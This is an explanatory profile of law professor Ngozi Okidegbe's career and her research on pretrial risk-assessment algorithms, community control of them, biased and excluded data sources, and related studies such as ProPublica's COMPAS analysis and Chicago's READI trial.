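# Ngozi Okidegbe: career and research on race, algorithms and criminal law

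## Education, legal practice and university posts

Ngozi Okidegbe is Professor of Law and Assistant Professor of Computing and Data Sciences at Boston University. She trained as a lawyer in Canada and works on criminal procedure, evidence, technology and racial justice. Most of her research since 2019 concerns the algorithms that American courts use to help decide whether to release or jail people before trial, and how those algorithms affect racially marginalized communities. She studies who controls the algorithms and whose knowledge goes into them, while statisticians who study them mostly focus on how well they predict.

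### What a pretrial algorithm is

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides what happens to the accused until the case is over. The law presumes the accused innocent, and the Supreme Court has called detention before trial a "carefully limited exception". The judge can release the accused on only a promise to return to court, add conditions such as regular check-ins, order detention, or set cash bail, which is money that the accused or someone else must pay for their release. A pretrial algorithm, or pretrial risk assessment, is a statistical tool made for this decision. It scores how likely the accused is to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial.

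The Public Safety Assessment is among the most widely used of these tools, and it is useful to study because its scoring rules are public. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a philanthropy now called Arnold Ventures, developed it in 2013. APPR's *Guide to Pretrial Advancement Readiness* gives the history, though APPR (Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research) trains courts to use the tool and so is not a neutral source. The researchers began with 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions and could use about half of them. In the rest, either the data had gaps or the accused had stayed in jail, which made it impossible to observe whether they would have turned up for court. The estimates therefore come from people whom judges had already chosen to release.

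Out of those cases the researchers drew nine factors, which APPR's *How the PSA Works* sets out. In most places staff look up the answers in local databases, and software converts them into points. A factor earns more points the more closely it went with the outcome in the original data. Different factors count toward different outcomes:

| Outcome | Factors that count | What the judge sees |
|---|---|---|
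| Missing a court date | Pending charge at the time of arrest; any prior conviction; missed court date in the past two years; older missed court date | Score from 1 to 6 |
| New arrest | Age; pending charge; prior misdemeanor conviction; prior felony conviction; prior violent conviction; missed court date in the past two years; prior sentence to incarceration | Score from 1 to 6 |
| New violent arrest | Current violent offense; current violent offense by someone aged 20 or younger; pending charge; any prior conviction; prior violent conviction | A flag, present or absent |

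A higher score means a worse predicted outcome. A pending charge counts toward the scores for all three outcomes. The scores don't include a person's job, housing or family ties, although the judge may hear about those separately.

APPR counts custodial arrests during release, as well as arrests by citation or summons. Arnold Ventures, in arguing for the tool, instead refers to the likelihood that a defendant "will commit a new crime". Arrests and crimes differ because police miss a good deal of crime and sometimes arrest people who have done nothing, so a forecast of arrests is partly a forecast of what the police will do.

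The scores don't produce a recommendation until a locality writes a policy, the Release Conditions Matrix, that pairs them with conditions of release. *Triage Score* (2026), a paper on the design of such instruments, points out that the scores are the same for all jurisdictions, while the matrix reflects local circumstances and values. Two people with identical records can therefore get different recommendations in neighboring counties. The judge receives a report with the scores, the answers behind them and the suggested conditions, and in most jurisdictions the prosecutor and the defense lawyer can see it too. According to APPR's guide, judges may release or jail anyone, whatever the scores, if local law permits.

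Reformers took up these tools because cash bail can keep a poor person in jail on a minor charge while a richer person facing a more serious one pays and leaves. Arnold Ventures argued that defendants under this pressure often plead guilty to crimes they may not have committed, just to get back to their work and families. It also argued that release should depend on whether the person will return to court and whether they will commit a crime in the meantime, and that money bail answers neither question. Risk scores seemed to offer a way to predict both. Nushin Sayfie, chief judge of Miami-Dade County in Florida, told ABC News that she hoped the new system would stop people being jailed simply because they could not afford a bond. She also wanted anyone who might pose a danger to see a judge before release. The idea appealed to people who would not normally agree about bail.

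Pretrial risk assessment tools spread fast. By 2018, when *The Champion*, the magazine of the American criminal defense bar, ran *Making Sense of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, more than 60 jurisdictions used one, and a quarter of the country's people lived in those jurisdictions. Some early backers later changed their minds. The Pretrial Justice Institute had promoted the tools for a decade, but in February 2020 it wrote that they could "no longer be a part of our solution", according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group.

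Many courts have nevertheless kept pretrial risk assessment tools. In June 2026, *Triage Score* reported that dozens of US jurisdictions still gave judges the Public Safety Assessment. APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment* says that Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah adopted it statewide, and that hundreds of thousands of assessments are completed each year. Some states regulate the use of such tools. A California law described in the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release* requires every pretrial agency that uses one to validate it at least once every three years. The council must also publish a yearly report that looks for possible bias in state-funded programs.

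The scores' effect on judges' decisions is less clear. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on artificial intelligence and judging, finds at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) cites a large randomized field trial in which giving judges the Public Safety Assessment scores had little impact on detention. If judges mostly decide without relying on the scores, the tools probably do less harm than their critics fear and less good than their sponsors promised.

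### From Montreal to Columbia

Okidegbe earned an honors degree in history from Concordia University in Montreal in 2010 and won a prize for the best undergraduate history thesis. The earliest publication on her Boston University CV is a 2011 book chapter, which appeared before she had a law degree. It covers the nineteenth-century debate over putting New York's police into uniform and is part of a German collection on uniforms as signs of state power.

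She then studied law at McGill University, also in Montreal, and graduated in 2015 with degrees in civil law, the code-based tradition that Quebec uses for private disputes, and common law, the judge-made tradition of the rest of Canada. As a student, she was president of McGill's Black Law Students' Association and a research assistant to Judge Juanita Westmoreland-Traoré and labor law professor Adelle Blackett. She also interned at the Centre for Research Action on Race Relations from 2012 to 2014.

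In 2013 she worked for Bello Adoke, then Nigeria's attorney general. Cardozo Law, which later hired her, says she researched what kept people from getting legal redress for HIV discrimination. In 2015 she published an article on what Nigeria's new anti-discrimination act would mean for people with HIV. Her first piece on law and technology was a 2014 commentary on online privacy in Canada. It discussed *Voltage Pictures v. John and Jane Doe*, in which a film company sought the names of internet subscribers it accused of illegal downloading.

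After McGill she clerked, doing research and drafting for judges. She spent part of 2015 with Justice Mbuyiseli Madlanga at the Constitutional Court of South Africa, and 2016–2017 with four justices of the Court of Appeal for Ontario. She joined the Ontario bar in 2017 (an earlier CV lists 2016) and practiced until 2018 at CaleyWray, a small labor law firm in Toronto. Her knowledge of criminal courts comes from outside her law practice, presumably in part from the clerkships.

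"A 'Bad Rap': *R. v. Skeete* and the Admissibility of Rap Lyric Evidence", published in the *Criminal Law Quarterly* in 2018, is the article that best shows where Okidegbe's research was heading. It questions the admission of defendants' own rap lyrics as evidence in Canadian criminal cases. Prosecutors sometimes offer such lyrics as proof that a defendant did, planned or knew about the sort of thing they describe. The judge must weigh what the lyrics prove against the prejudice they may cause. Violent boasting is a convention of rap, and a jury may mistake a performance for a confession. Cardozo Law described her wider project at the time as the study of how race, and ideas about race, affect procedure and evidence in criminal justice. According to her CV, two Canadian reference works on evidence cite the article.

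It involves no algorithm, but the worry applies almost unchanged to risk scores. In both cases, information presented in court looks like plain fact, though ideas about race may have shaped how it was produced and how the court interprets it.

She soon moved to algorithms, while studying for a master's degree at Columbia Law School in New York. She finished the degree in 2019 as a James Kent Scholar, an academic honor. A 2021 CV from Cardozo Law lists an April 2019 talk, "The Case Against Proprietary Algorithms", at a New York University conference on race and intellectual property. Two months later she presented a paper on the democratizing potential of algorithms at a writing workshop for Black women who teach law.

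### Cardozo and Boston University

In July 2019 Okidegbe became the first Harold A. Stevens Visiting Assistant Professor at Cardozo, a law school in New York City, and a year later she became an assistant professor there. According to Cardozo Law's announcement, the paper she presented to win the permanent job was about the role of algorithms in bail decisions. She taught evidence, criminal law and critical race theory, which is legal scholarship on how law creates and preserves racial hierarchy. In these three years she also gave a lecture in Kansas on race and algorithms, finished the bail paper for the *Connecticut Law Review*, and presented drafts of "Discredited Data", her article on where the algorithms' data come from, at more than a dozen workshops and seminars.

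In June 2020, while at Cardozo, Okidegbe co-created the Decarceration Law Professors' Works in Progress Series, a workshop where law professors present unfinished papers (decarceration means reducing the number of people in jail and prison). She has since left Cardozo, but her 2025 CV still lists her as chair of the series' planning committee. She also presented her own drafts there in 2020, 2021, 2023 and 2024.

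BU Law announced Okidegbe's move to Boston on June 13, 2022, and she began that July as associate professor of law and assistant professor of computing and data sciences. The school called her the first professor with a dual appointment in BU Law and the university's Faculty of Computing and Data Sciences. In Boston University's *Ngozi Okidegbe joins the Law and CDS Faculty at BU*, Mayank Varia, who directed the university's center for civic technology, expected her to supply "legal and social context" for much of the center's work. He also read her scholarship as showing that algorithms could give excluded communities a voice but could equally make existing injustices worse.

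Okidegbe's joint post involves teaching in both law and computing. In fall 2025, according to her Boston University law school profile page, *Ngozi Okidegbe*, she taught the rules of evidence to law students and co-taught Social Justice for Data Science, an undergraduate course for the computing faculty. According to its description, algorithms in criminal justice, housing, healthcare and other fields often pass for neutral aids while their predictions reinforce old forms of racial, class and gender subordination. The course aims to teach students to spot these problems and engage with them critically.

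Okidegbe also developed a lecture series of the same name in fall 2023 with Allison McDonald, a computing professor. It brought scholars from law, computer science, the humanities and the social sciences to the university for four sessions. By 2025–2026, law students could earn half a credit for attending both this series and a second one on technology and policy. They had to read a paper by each speaker and write a short response with three questions. Okidegbe and Stacey Dogan were the listed instructors for spring 2026.

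From 2022 to 2025 she held the Moorman-Simon Interdisciplinary Career Development Professorship at Boston University. She also received the 2024 Derrick A. Bell Jr. Award from the Minority Groups Section of the Association of American Law Schools. The award is named after the first tenured African-American professor at Harvard Law School. According to Boston University's *Professor Ngozi Okidegbe Receives the AALS Minority Groups Section*, it goes each year to a junior faculty member for an extraordinary contribution to legal education, the legal system or social justice through activism, mentoring, teaching or scholarship.

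In 2026, *New Faculty Appointments for Three Black Scholars*, a notice in the *Journal of Blacks in Higher Education*, reported Okidegbe's promotion to full professor of law. Many pages still list her as an associate professor, including the law school profile with her 2025–2026 courses. A newer Boston University profile gives her the additional title of Michaels Faculty Research Scholar. Her computing appointment is still at the rank of assistant professor.

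Her 2025 CV lists three roles outside the university that she had held since July 2022: faculty associate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, affiliate fellow of Yale Law School's Information Society Project, and advisory board member of EPIC. From 2020 to 2022 she was on the program committee of the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, a computer science meeting where much of the technical work on algorithmic bias appears.

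## Who controls bail algorithms: the lecture of 2020 and the article of 2022

### The Kansas lecture

On February 28, 2020, Okidegbe gave the keynote at a University of Kansas law symposium on how new technologies affect work. In *When They Hear Us*, Okidegbe (2020) began with the use of predictions at every stage of daily criminal law practice. Police use algorithms to identify people at high risk of committing or suffering violence. Bail judges consult them about release, and sentencing judges consult them about whether to impose prison or how long a sentence should be. Parole boards consult them about whether to release a prisoner.

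According to Okidegbe, reformers think bail decisions based on measured risk will be less arbitrary than those based on an official's whim. They think courts could then jail fewer people and narrow racial gaps without endangering anyone. Racial justice scholars answer that the risk factors reflect past inequality, so the tools reproduce it and make it look scientific. Okidegbe sided with the scholars about the tools then in use, for four reasons.

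One of Okidegbe's criticisms concerns the risk factors. Most tools leave out race and treat an arrest record the same way for everybody. She cites research finding that arrests are often worse at predicting whether Black defendants will commit a crime before trial. Police also arrest people from marginalized communities more often, so these defendants are more likely to get high scores based on poor evidence. Okidegbe further objects that the tools treat changeable circumstances as fixed. Someone who forgets a court date might turn up if the court sent a reminder, but the score records only the risk that they will miss it.

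Okidegbe also objects that the algorithms don't account for the harms of detention, which can damage a person's health and income, break up a household and leave the neighborhood less safe. Finally, she criticizes the fact that most jurisdictions had chosen privately developed tools, with little transparency and no say for the people most affected.

Some of this doesn't apply to the Public Safety Assessment, because its rules are public and it doesn't count every past arrest. But none of its nine factors measures how jail would affect the accused or their children.

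Defenders of the tools reply that even a flawed algorithm may make better decisions than current judges, who are often arbitrary and sometimes biased. Okidegbe agrees about the judges but answers that the algorithms share their faults and look objective, which makes the racism in them harder to contest. Her argument is stronger against secret tools than public ones, because a defense lawyer can read the Public Safety Assessment's point table but can't read a judge's hunches.

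Okidegbe said the existing tools should be eliminated, but she doubted that resistance alone would achieve this, since governments everywhere were turning to cheap technical fixes and more radical change seemed politically unachievable. The published text gives the example of New York, which in April 2020 scaled back a 2019 law that had ended cash bail for many lesser charges. She therefore proposed that the communities most affected should design, run and oversee any algorithms the courts use.

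She hoped this would give communities that mass imprisonment has stripped of votes and money some control over the system, and make officials answer to them. She also hoped that people who know how policing works on their own streets could spot risk factors that a statistician would miss. She did not promise that fewer people would go to jail. According to a note in the published lecture, her position on including communities "has evolved", and the note refers readers to the article she was then writing.

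### Three kinds of exclusion

In *The Democratizing Potential Of Algorithms?*, Okidegbe (2022) asked who makes decisions about pretrial algorithms. Most legal scholars had asked whether the algorithms predict well or reduce jail populations. The article appeared in March 2022, after she had presented it at nine events listed in a 2023 CV.

Jessica Eaglin, a legal scholar whose work on risk assessment Okidegbe had cited in Kansas, reviewed the article in November 2021 for Jotwell, an online journal that recommends new legal scholarship. She describes three levels of exclusion that Okidegbe identifies.

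Developers of bail algorithms decide what to predict and which facts count, mostly without input from the people who will be scored. The Public Safety Assessment, for instance, counts court dates a person missed more than two years ago. Someone who missed court because a shift ran late might have an opinion on whether that should count, but no obvious way to give it to the developers.

Algorithms came into pretrial practice just as communities were finding their own effective ways to fight the harms of cash bail. When a county replaces bail with an algorithm, those communities are again shut out of the decision. It is presumably easier to campaign against the way a judge sets bail than against a formula that a foundation wrote in another state.

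Okidegbe argues that bail algorithms make it harder for people to take part in democratic life. People who are needlessly detained or supervised lose money, social standing and political influence. The communities with the least power over the tool therefore lose more power each time it helps put someone in jail. This is the hardest of her charges to attribute to algorithms in particular, because cash bail has the same effect. It also depends on the scores changing what judges do, and the field trial of the Public Safety Assessment found little impact on detention.

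Boston University's *Algorithms Were Supposed to Reduce Bias in Criminal Justice*, a 2023 article about her research, presents a narrower version of the argument as an "input problem" with three parts. Courts and counties often don't disclose whether or how they use a pretrial algorithm, and many adopt one without asking the marginalized communities it will affect most. Those communities rarely help build the tools. Where the public can comment, the comments rarely change anything.

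The last part matters most for reform, because public comment is the usual remedy. Eaglin notes that places from New York City to Sacramento were passing or considering laws that require public oversight before officials adopt such tools. Okidegbe considers focus groups, public hearings and appointed citizen boards, and objects that they all let people react to a plan but leave officials to decide whether to have a tool at all. She thinks they can even do damage, because officials can cite the consultation as proof that the tool is legitimate while keeping all the power. She later extended this criticism to government algorithms in general in *To Democratize Algorithms*, where she calls such reforms deliberative approaches.

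### The bail reform commission

Okidegbe wants a power-shifting approach, which gives the affected communities authority over whether and how a court uses an algorithm. Her model is a local bail reform commission. As Eaglin describes it, the commission would make the key decisions about adopting, implementing and overseeing a pretrial algorithm. Its community members would represent the communities most affected, meaning Black people with some direct connection to incarceration or crime. In Kansas, Okidegbe had suggested formerly incarcerated people and victims of crime.

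Technical experts would also sit on the commission. Their knowledge would help, but members who can't follow the statistics may end up deferring to them. Okidegbe wants the commission's design to prevent such differences in power. Her most concrete proposal for this, made in the Kansas lecture, is that every algorithm include a harm reduction component, made up of factors that count against detention, such as being the main caregiver of a young child. The experts could advise on that component, but the community commissioners alone would control it.

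Suppose a county wants to stop jailing people who can't pay bail, and its court administrators propose using the Public Safety Assessment. They publish the scoring rules and a draft of the matrix that turns scores into recommendations, then hold a public hearing. A woman says her son missed two court dates because nobody told him the courtroom had moved. A man who spent a month in jail on a charge that prosecutors later dropped asks the county not to adopt any tool. The administrators promise a yearly report on racial disparities and go ahead. The hearing has improved the plan a little, but the administrators never seriously considered the man's request, and they can now tell critics that they consulted the public.

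If a commission of six community members and three specialists made the decision instead, it would first ask whether the county needs scores at all. It might try text message reminders for six months, see how many more people come to court, and vote against using scores. Or it might vote for them and write a matrix under which no score leads to a recommendation of detention, and caring for a small child counts toward release. If a mother scored 4 out of 6 for missing court, the judge would see a recommendation of weekly check-ins under the administrators' matrix, but a text reminder under the commission's. A year later, the commission would review the results and could end the use of the tool by its own vote.

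Even this commission would have less control than Okidegbe proposed in Kansas, since under that proposal the commissioners would create the formula itself. A county that adopts the Public Safety Assessment can rewrite only the matrix. To control the formula, the commission would need its own tool, which takes data, money and statisticians, and it would then depend more on the experts.

### Objections

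Okidegbe expected a good deal of resistance, and Eaglin lists where she thought it would come from.

Some critics of giving ordinary people more say over criminal law fear "penal populism", in which an angry public demands harsher punishment. Risk scores appealed partly because they might restrain such demands. A commission that included crime victims could design a harsh tool. Okidegbe had conceded in the lecture that moving power to communities "may not necessarily change outcomes". She thought it mattered anyway, because the system had long served wealthier and whiter communities and excluded the ones that would gain power. Her position is consistent, but people who support the commission only as a way to empty jails can't be sure it will do so.

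People who build and promote algorithms may object that a commission's tool would predict less well. Her criticisms in Kansas are part of a reply, because if arrest records are a poor guide to the behavior of Black defendants, the existing tools are less accurate for those defendants than they look. She also wants the tool to weigh the harm of detention, which even an accurate forecast can't do. Still, the objection has some force against combining the forecast and the harm in one number. If being a caregiver lowers a person's risk score, the score no longer estimates the chance that they will miss court. It would be cleaner to leave the forecast alone and put the caregiver rule in the matrix, where a county already makes its value judgments.

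Judges, too, might refuse to use a tool that community members had built. They already use existing tools selectively. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges, 44 percent of those assigned to pretrial hearings in four large urban courts, between July 2022 and July 2023. The hearings typically lasted about five minutes, and judges often went into them with little information. They relied on the risk score only when it helped them.

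One judge found the score useful mainly when it was very high or very low. Another used it when he had rushed into court without time to read the file. A third, called Judge Garcia in the study, described rejecting a high score for a 62-year-old charged over about 0.1 gram of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal history. Esthappan later watched her detain a man with a low score because he had carried a high-capacity gun magazine.

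The judges also worried that if they released someone who went on to hurt a person, the story could be in the paper the next day. Jailing someone harmless carried no similar risk. So judges already face the public pressure that worries critics of lay commissions. Esthappan concludes that judges use scores selectively in ways that legitimate punitive decisions, and that removing bias from the algorithm wouldn't change this. But some of the interviews suggest that judges also use their discretion to be lenient. Judge Garcia was more lenient than the tool with the 62-year-old, and another judge admitted to using scores to justify a decision when a victim wanted the accused locked up. Esthappan acknowledges that the interviews, which record what judges say about their own habits, can't show how the scores change who goes to jail.

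Research from Kentucky suggests that the form of the advice matters. In *Who decides?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, McKay (2025) reports that adding recommendations changed judges' bail decisions even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same. Judges may ignore a number but still respond to a suggested action. If so, the matrix is probably the most valuable thing a commission could control. But the Kansas lecture includes no rule requiring judges to follow the matrix, and without one the commission would control only the advice they receive.

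Some members of the communities themselves may still object to any formula, whoever writes it, because they think a court should judge the person in front of it and not a statistical group. Okidegbe's harm reduction factors would weaken this objection by taking more of a person's life into account, but they would not answer it, because they would still apply to everyone who meets the criteria.

Eaglin says "the resistance really makes the point". If so many people would reject real community control, she reasons, then governing by algorithm isn't compatible with a racial justice agenda, and we should ask why society won't consider the other ways of reducing incarceration that affected communities have already begun to imagine. Okidegbe concludes, more cautiously, that shifting power may be impossible to reconcile with what algorithm reformers want. She was blunter when she told Boston University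 that if giving communities this much authority is too much, "we can't, in the same breath, call this a racial justice project".

Eaglin's inference seems too quick. It counts every objection as support, which makes it very hard to refute, and it overlooks how the objections differ. A judge who wants to protect her own discretion does illustrate the point about power. But a statistician who warns that a tool will misjudge who comes back to court may simply be right, and so may a defendant who doesn't want to be scored by anybody.

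### The case for no tools at all

Many civil rights groups agree with that defendant. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' statement *Pretrial Risk Assessments* calls for ending money bail and releasing most accused people without any risk assessment. Its 119 signatories include the American Civil Liberties Union, the NAACP and more than a dozen community bail funds, which pay to get people out of jail. By December 2019, opposition was widespread enough that the Safety and Justice Challenge's *Civil Rights and Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2019) set out to explain it and describe reforms that would avoid the tools or sharply limit them.

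The coalition thinks that only a prompt individual hearing, with a defense lawyer present and the burden of proof on the prosecution, can justify detention. If a place uses a tool anyway, the coalition says that the tool must never recommend detention and that its design must be public. The tool should also express its forecast as the chance of success, for example an 80 percent likelihood of coming to every court date. If the tool doesn't measurably reduce the number of people in jail, the county should withdraw it until it does.

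The coalition also wants a funded community advisory board, assisted by data scientists, which looks a lot like Okidegbe's commission. The board could pause or roll back a tool, but only "in concert with elected officials". Okidegbe's commission would hold the power itself, including the power to refuse a tool at the start. But the coalition demands fewer people in jail, a result her commission wouldn't have to achieve.

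In her Kansas lecture, Okidegbe had argued that only criticizing algorithms was becoming "increasingly unsustainable" because they were here to stay. Many courts did keep them, but resistance achieved more than she expected. The Pretrial Justice Institute dropped its support for the tools in the same month as the lecture, and in November 2020 California's voters repealed a law that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessment.

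That vote left California with cash bail. In 2023 the California Reparations Task Force's *Policies Addressing the Unjust Legal System* recommended that the legislature abolish it. If lawmakers turn to an algorithm again, the task force wants them to take "special care" that it does not perpetuate the same biases. The task force cites the Boston University article on Okidegbe's research in support.

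## Where the data come from: "Discredited Data" (2022)

A community commission that built its own bail algorithm would still need data, and the easiest to get are the records that police and courts already keep. Okidegbe was working on this problem while she finished the article on who controls the algorithms. Her CV lists drafts of "Discredited Data" at two workshops in June 2020. An early 2021 version (Cardozo School of Law, 2021) lists it as a work in progress, alongside the unfinished papers "Against Carceral Data" and "Trading in Community Secrets". An updated version from Cardozo School of Law lists it as accepted by the *Cornell Law Review*.

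Her main claim hardly changed after that. The abstract for her June 2021 talk in SMU's *CJR Scholarship Workshop Series* is almost word for word the one the journal printed in November 2022. She presented the work at the University of Windsor in Canada in 2024 with the subtitle "the Epistemic Origins of Algorithmic Discrimination". "Epistemic" means to do with knowledge, and the article is about whose knowledge goes into a risk score.

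### The argument

*Discredited Data* (Okidegbe, 2022) begins with what Okidegbe calls the biased data problem. Many scholars argue that pretrial algorithms discriminate because they are built on records that reflect unequal policing and punishment. Okidegbe had made a version of this criticism in Kansas, about arrest records. The obvious remedy for this problem is to repair the data.

Okidegbe accepts that the data are biased but denies that bias is the only cause. Pretrial algorithms are also "exclusively built and trained" with data from the police, the courts and pretrial services agencies, which assess and supervise people awaiting trial. She calls these carceral knowledge sources. Even if their records were corrected, the same institutions would still decide what to record. For example, a county that deleted every unjust arrest from its database still wouldn't know why people miss court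 if its staff had never asked them.

The communities most affected by the criminal legal system also have knowledge of it. Okidegbe calls what they produce community knowledge sources, which she treats as one kind of non-carceral source. People who build algorithms have traditionally discredited this knowledge and left it out. She told Boston University that relying on police and court data "puts forth this narrative that these communities have no knowledge to add", and that change would require a different view of who is credible. For example, a clerk's note that a man failed to appear enters the database as fact, while his sister's explanation is treated as an anecdote, even if she is right and the note is misleading.

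She also told Boston University that people wrongly think algorithms are built only with quantitative data. Engineers first meet policymakers, and perhaps judges, to decide what problem the tool should solve and which datasets to use.

The Public Safety Assessment, for example, reflects design choices that may well be good but could not have been derived from the data. According to Utah Courts' *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*, earlier tools built from several jurisdictions' data combined the risks of missing court and of new criminal activity in one raw score. The designers of the newer tool chose to keep the two risks separate. They also based every answer on a person's adult record, according to Utah Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018).

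Okidegbe wants a "paradigmatic shift" toward non-carceral sources. She claims only that using community knowledge "offers a path" to algorithms with the potential for just outcomes.

A possible example of such knowledge, though not one of Okidegbe's, comes from the Bail Project, a charity that pays people's bail. One of its workers in Kentucky told The Intercept (2020) that homeless clients do return to court when they get help, which the algorithm wouldn't show. The court has a record of the dates they missed, but probably not that a ride would have got them there.

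### Scoring one defendant

Working through an example score makes Okidegbe's point easier to understand. Police have arrested Leo, a hypothetical 22-year-old, for shoplifting. He has an open charge for driving on a suspended license and one old misdemeanor conviction. He missed a court date last year and another three years ago. He has never been sentenced to jail or prison.

The points below come from *PSA Scoring Grids*, published by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL). A dash means the factor doesn't count toward that outcome. Courts must use software because APPR (2022) prohibits scoring by hand.

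| Factor | Leo's answer | Missing court | New arrest | Violence flag | Who makes the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 22 | – | 2 | – | Police |
| Current offense is violent | No | – | – | 0 | Police |
| Pending charge | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 | Police and court |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | Court |
| Prior felony conviction | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | Court |
| Prior violent conviction | No | – | 0 | 0 | Court |
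| Missed court in past two years | Once | 2 | 1 | – | Court |
| Missed court before that | Once | 1 | – | – | Court |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – | Court |
| **Total points** | | **5** | **7** | **2** | |

One conviction of either kind is enough for the point in both the missing-court score and the violence flag. Leo has 5 of the 7 possible points for missing court. The software then converts his totals for missing court and new arrest to the six-point scales the judge sees.

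Every row depends on something that a police officer or a court official wrote down. Leo contributes nothing except his age and his past.

Leo's pending charge is an example of the biased data problem. It adds 3 of the 7 points in his new arrest total, more than any other factor, although no court has convicted him of it. If police patrol his street more heavily than others, he is more likely to have an open charge than someone across town who drives the same way.

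His missed court date last year shows the other problem. Suppose he stayed home with his sister's children because she was in the hospital. The court's record is accurate, and fairer policing wouldn't change it. But the grid has no place for his reason for missing court, or for the fact that his sister has since recovered. Without that missed date, his total for missing court would be 3 instead of 5.

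Okidegbe's distinction holds here, because cleaning up the arrest data might help Leo with the charge but would not help with the missed date.

### What ProPublica found

The best-known evidence of biased scores comes from a 2016 study by the nonprofit news organization ProPublica, which examined a different risk tool, COMPAS, in Florida. According to Boston University's summary, among people who didn't reoffend, the tool labeled Black people high risk about twice as often as white people.

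The finding is a decade old, and the dispute that followed made it harder to interpret. Chicago Policy Review's *Risk Assessment Instruments as a Part of Bail Reform* explains that there are two ways to define an unbiased prediction, one that ProPublica used and another that COMPAS satisfied. No realistic tool can satisfy both when groups have different rates of reoffending.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that 60 percent of the people a tool labels high risk are later arrested, and 20 percent of those it labels low risk, whatever their race. In that sense the labels are fair. Now take two groups of 100 people:

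| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Later arrested | 40 | 28 |
| Not arrested | 60 | 72 |
| Not arrested, but labeled high risk | 20 | 8 |
| Share of those not arrested who were labeled high risk | 33% | 11% |

A harmless person in group A is three times as likely to get the high-risk label as one in the other group, though the label means the same thing in both groups. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2021) treats this conflict as a reason to move from formal to substantive fairness, which means looking beyond the formulas.

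"Discredited Data" gives another reason to look beyond the two definitions of fairness. The table counts arrests, so part of the gap between 40 and 28 may come from police decisions about whom to arrest. Applying either definition would not reveal this, because both rely on the arrest record being accurate.

### Can new sources escape an unequal past?

Mayson's *Bias In, Bias Out* gives the most serious reason to doubt that better data sources will be enough. Critics of risk assessment usually want to remove factors that correlate with race, adjust the algorithm to equalize its predictions, or abandon algorithms. Mayson thinks these strategies are superficial at best and may be counterproductive, because the inequality is inherent in prediction. Any forecast uses the past to guess the future, so an unequal past produces an unequal forecast, whether an algorithm or a judge makes it.

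Community knowledge only partly avoids this problem. It can help where the records measure behavior badly, as when arrests are used as a measure of crime. But some of the inequality is real. A man with no fixed address is more likely to miss a letter about his hearing, and if his neighbors supply that fact, his risk score goes up. Okidegbe seems to agree, writing in *Beyond More Accurate Algorithms* (2023) that even accurate tools would give racially disparate predictions.

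New sources of data could also harm defendants. Neighbors know about feuds, drinking and eviction notices that no police officer has recorded, and a court could use this information to keep someone in jail. A community that controlled the tool could refuse to include such facts, but the protection would then come more from that control than from the source of the data. "Discredited Data" therefore depends heavily on Okidegbe's case for a power-shifting approach.

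A community-informed tool would also need an outcome to predict. It could keep the current outcomes, missed court dates and new crimes, and add new factors, such as whether the person has a ride to court. Validation would then simply involve scoring people, releasing them and checking what happened. This would work reasonably well for missed court dates, because courts know who appeared, but much less well for new crimes, because the test would still rely on police records to determine who committed them. If residents identified a danger that rarely leads to arrest, their factor would seem to have no predictive value.

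The tool could instead predict, for example, who would lose a job or a home if detained. A county would have to follow people for months to collect those data. Even then, it could observe the harm of detention only in people whom judges jail, and missed court dates only in people whom they release.

The most useful forecast might be of who would come to court if somebody helped them. A person's risk score doesn't measure the effect of help. To test the forecast properly, a county would have to offer help to some people at random and compare them with the rest.

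### The Chicago gun violence trial

Researchers in Chicago ran an experiment of this kind, but it tested referral to a support program, not release before trial. In *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence*, Bhatt, Heller and colleagues (2023) evaluated READI, which offered men 18 months of paid work along with cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to notice and change harmful patterns of thought. Arnold Ventures was among the funders.

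The program was meant for the men in five violent neighborhoods who were most likely to shoot someone or be shot, and it found them in three ways. An algorithm used police records of arrests and victimization to predict who would be involved in gun violence over the next 18 months. Outreach workers with long experience in the neighborhoods recommended men they knew or had heard about. A smaller group came from among men leaving jail or prison. The researchers then randomly assigned 2,456 men to an offer of a place in the program or to a control group, whose members could use any other services they found.

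The men referred were in great danger. Before the study, 35 percent of them had been shot. Over the next 20 months, the control group suffered more than 11 shooting and homicide victimizations for every 100 men. Of those offered a place, 55 percent came for at least a day, which is impressive for men who distrusted most institutions.

The program had no detectable effect on the main measure, an index of serious violence. Arrests for shootings and homicides fell by an estimated 64 percent among participants, but this result was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing several outcomes.

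The men referred by outreach workers did much better. In the revised version of the study, Bhatt and colleagues report that arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79 percent in this group and victimizations by 43 percent. The researchers had planned the comparison between referral routes in advance, so they didn't find this pattern by searching through the data.

The outreach workers also seem to have known things the police data missed. Bhatt and colleagues compared men with the same predicted risk and found that those referred by outreach workers were later involved in gun violence more often than those referred by the algorithm. This is good evidence for Okidegbe's claim that communities hold relevant knowledge that official records lack.

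It is weaker evidence for a shift away from carceral data. Violence fell only among outreach referrals who also had a high predicted risk based on police data, so the two sources worked better together than either alone. It is unclear why the outreach group did better. Its members may have received more of the program, and staff often passed over men they felt weren't "ready". The researchers also measured the results with administrative records, including police arrests.

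Applying the result to bail is even harder. In Chicago, an outreach worker who thought a man was likely to shoot someone could get him a job offer, but in a bail hearing the same opinion would be a reason to jail him. If outreach workers gave judges that sort of information, people would presumably soon stop sharing it with them.

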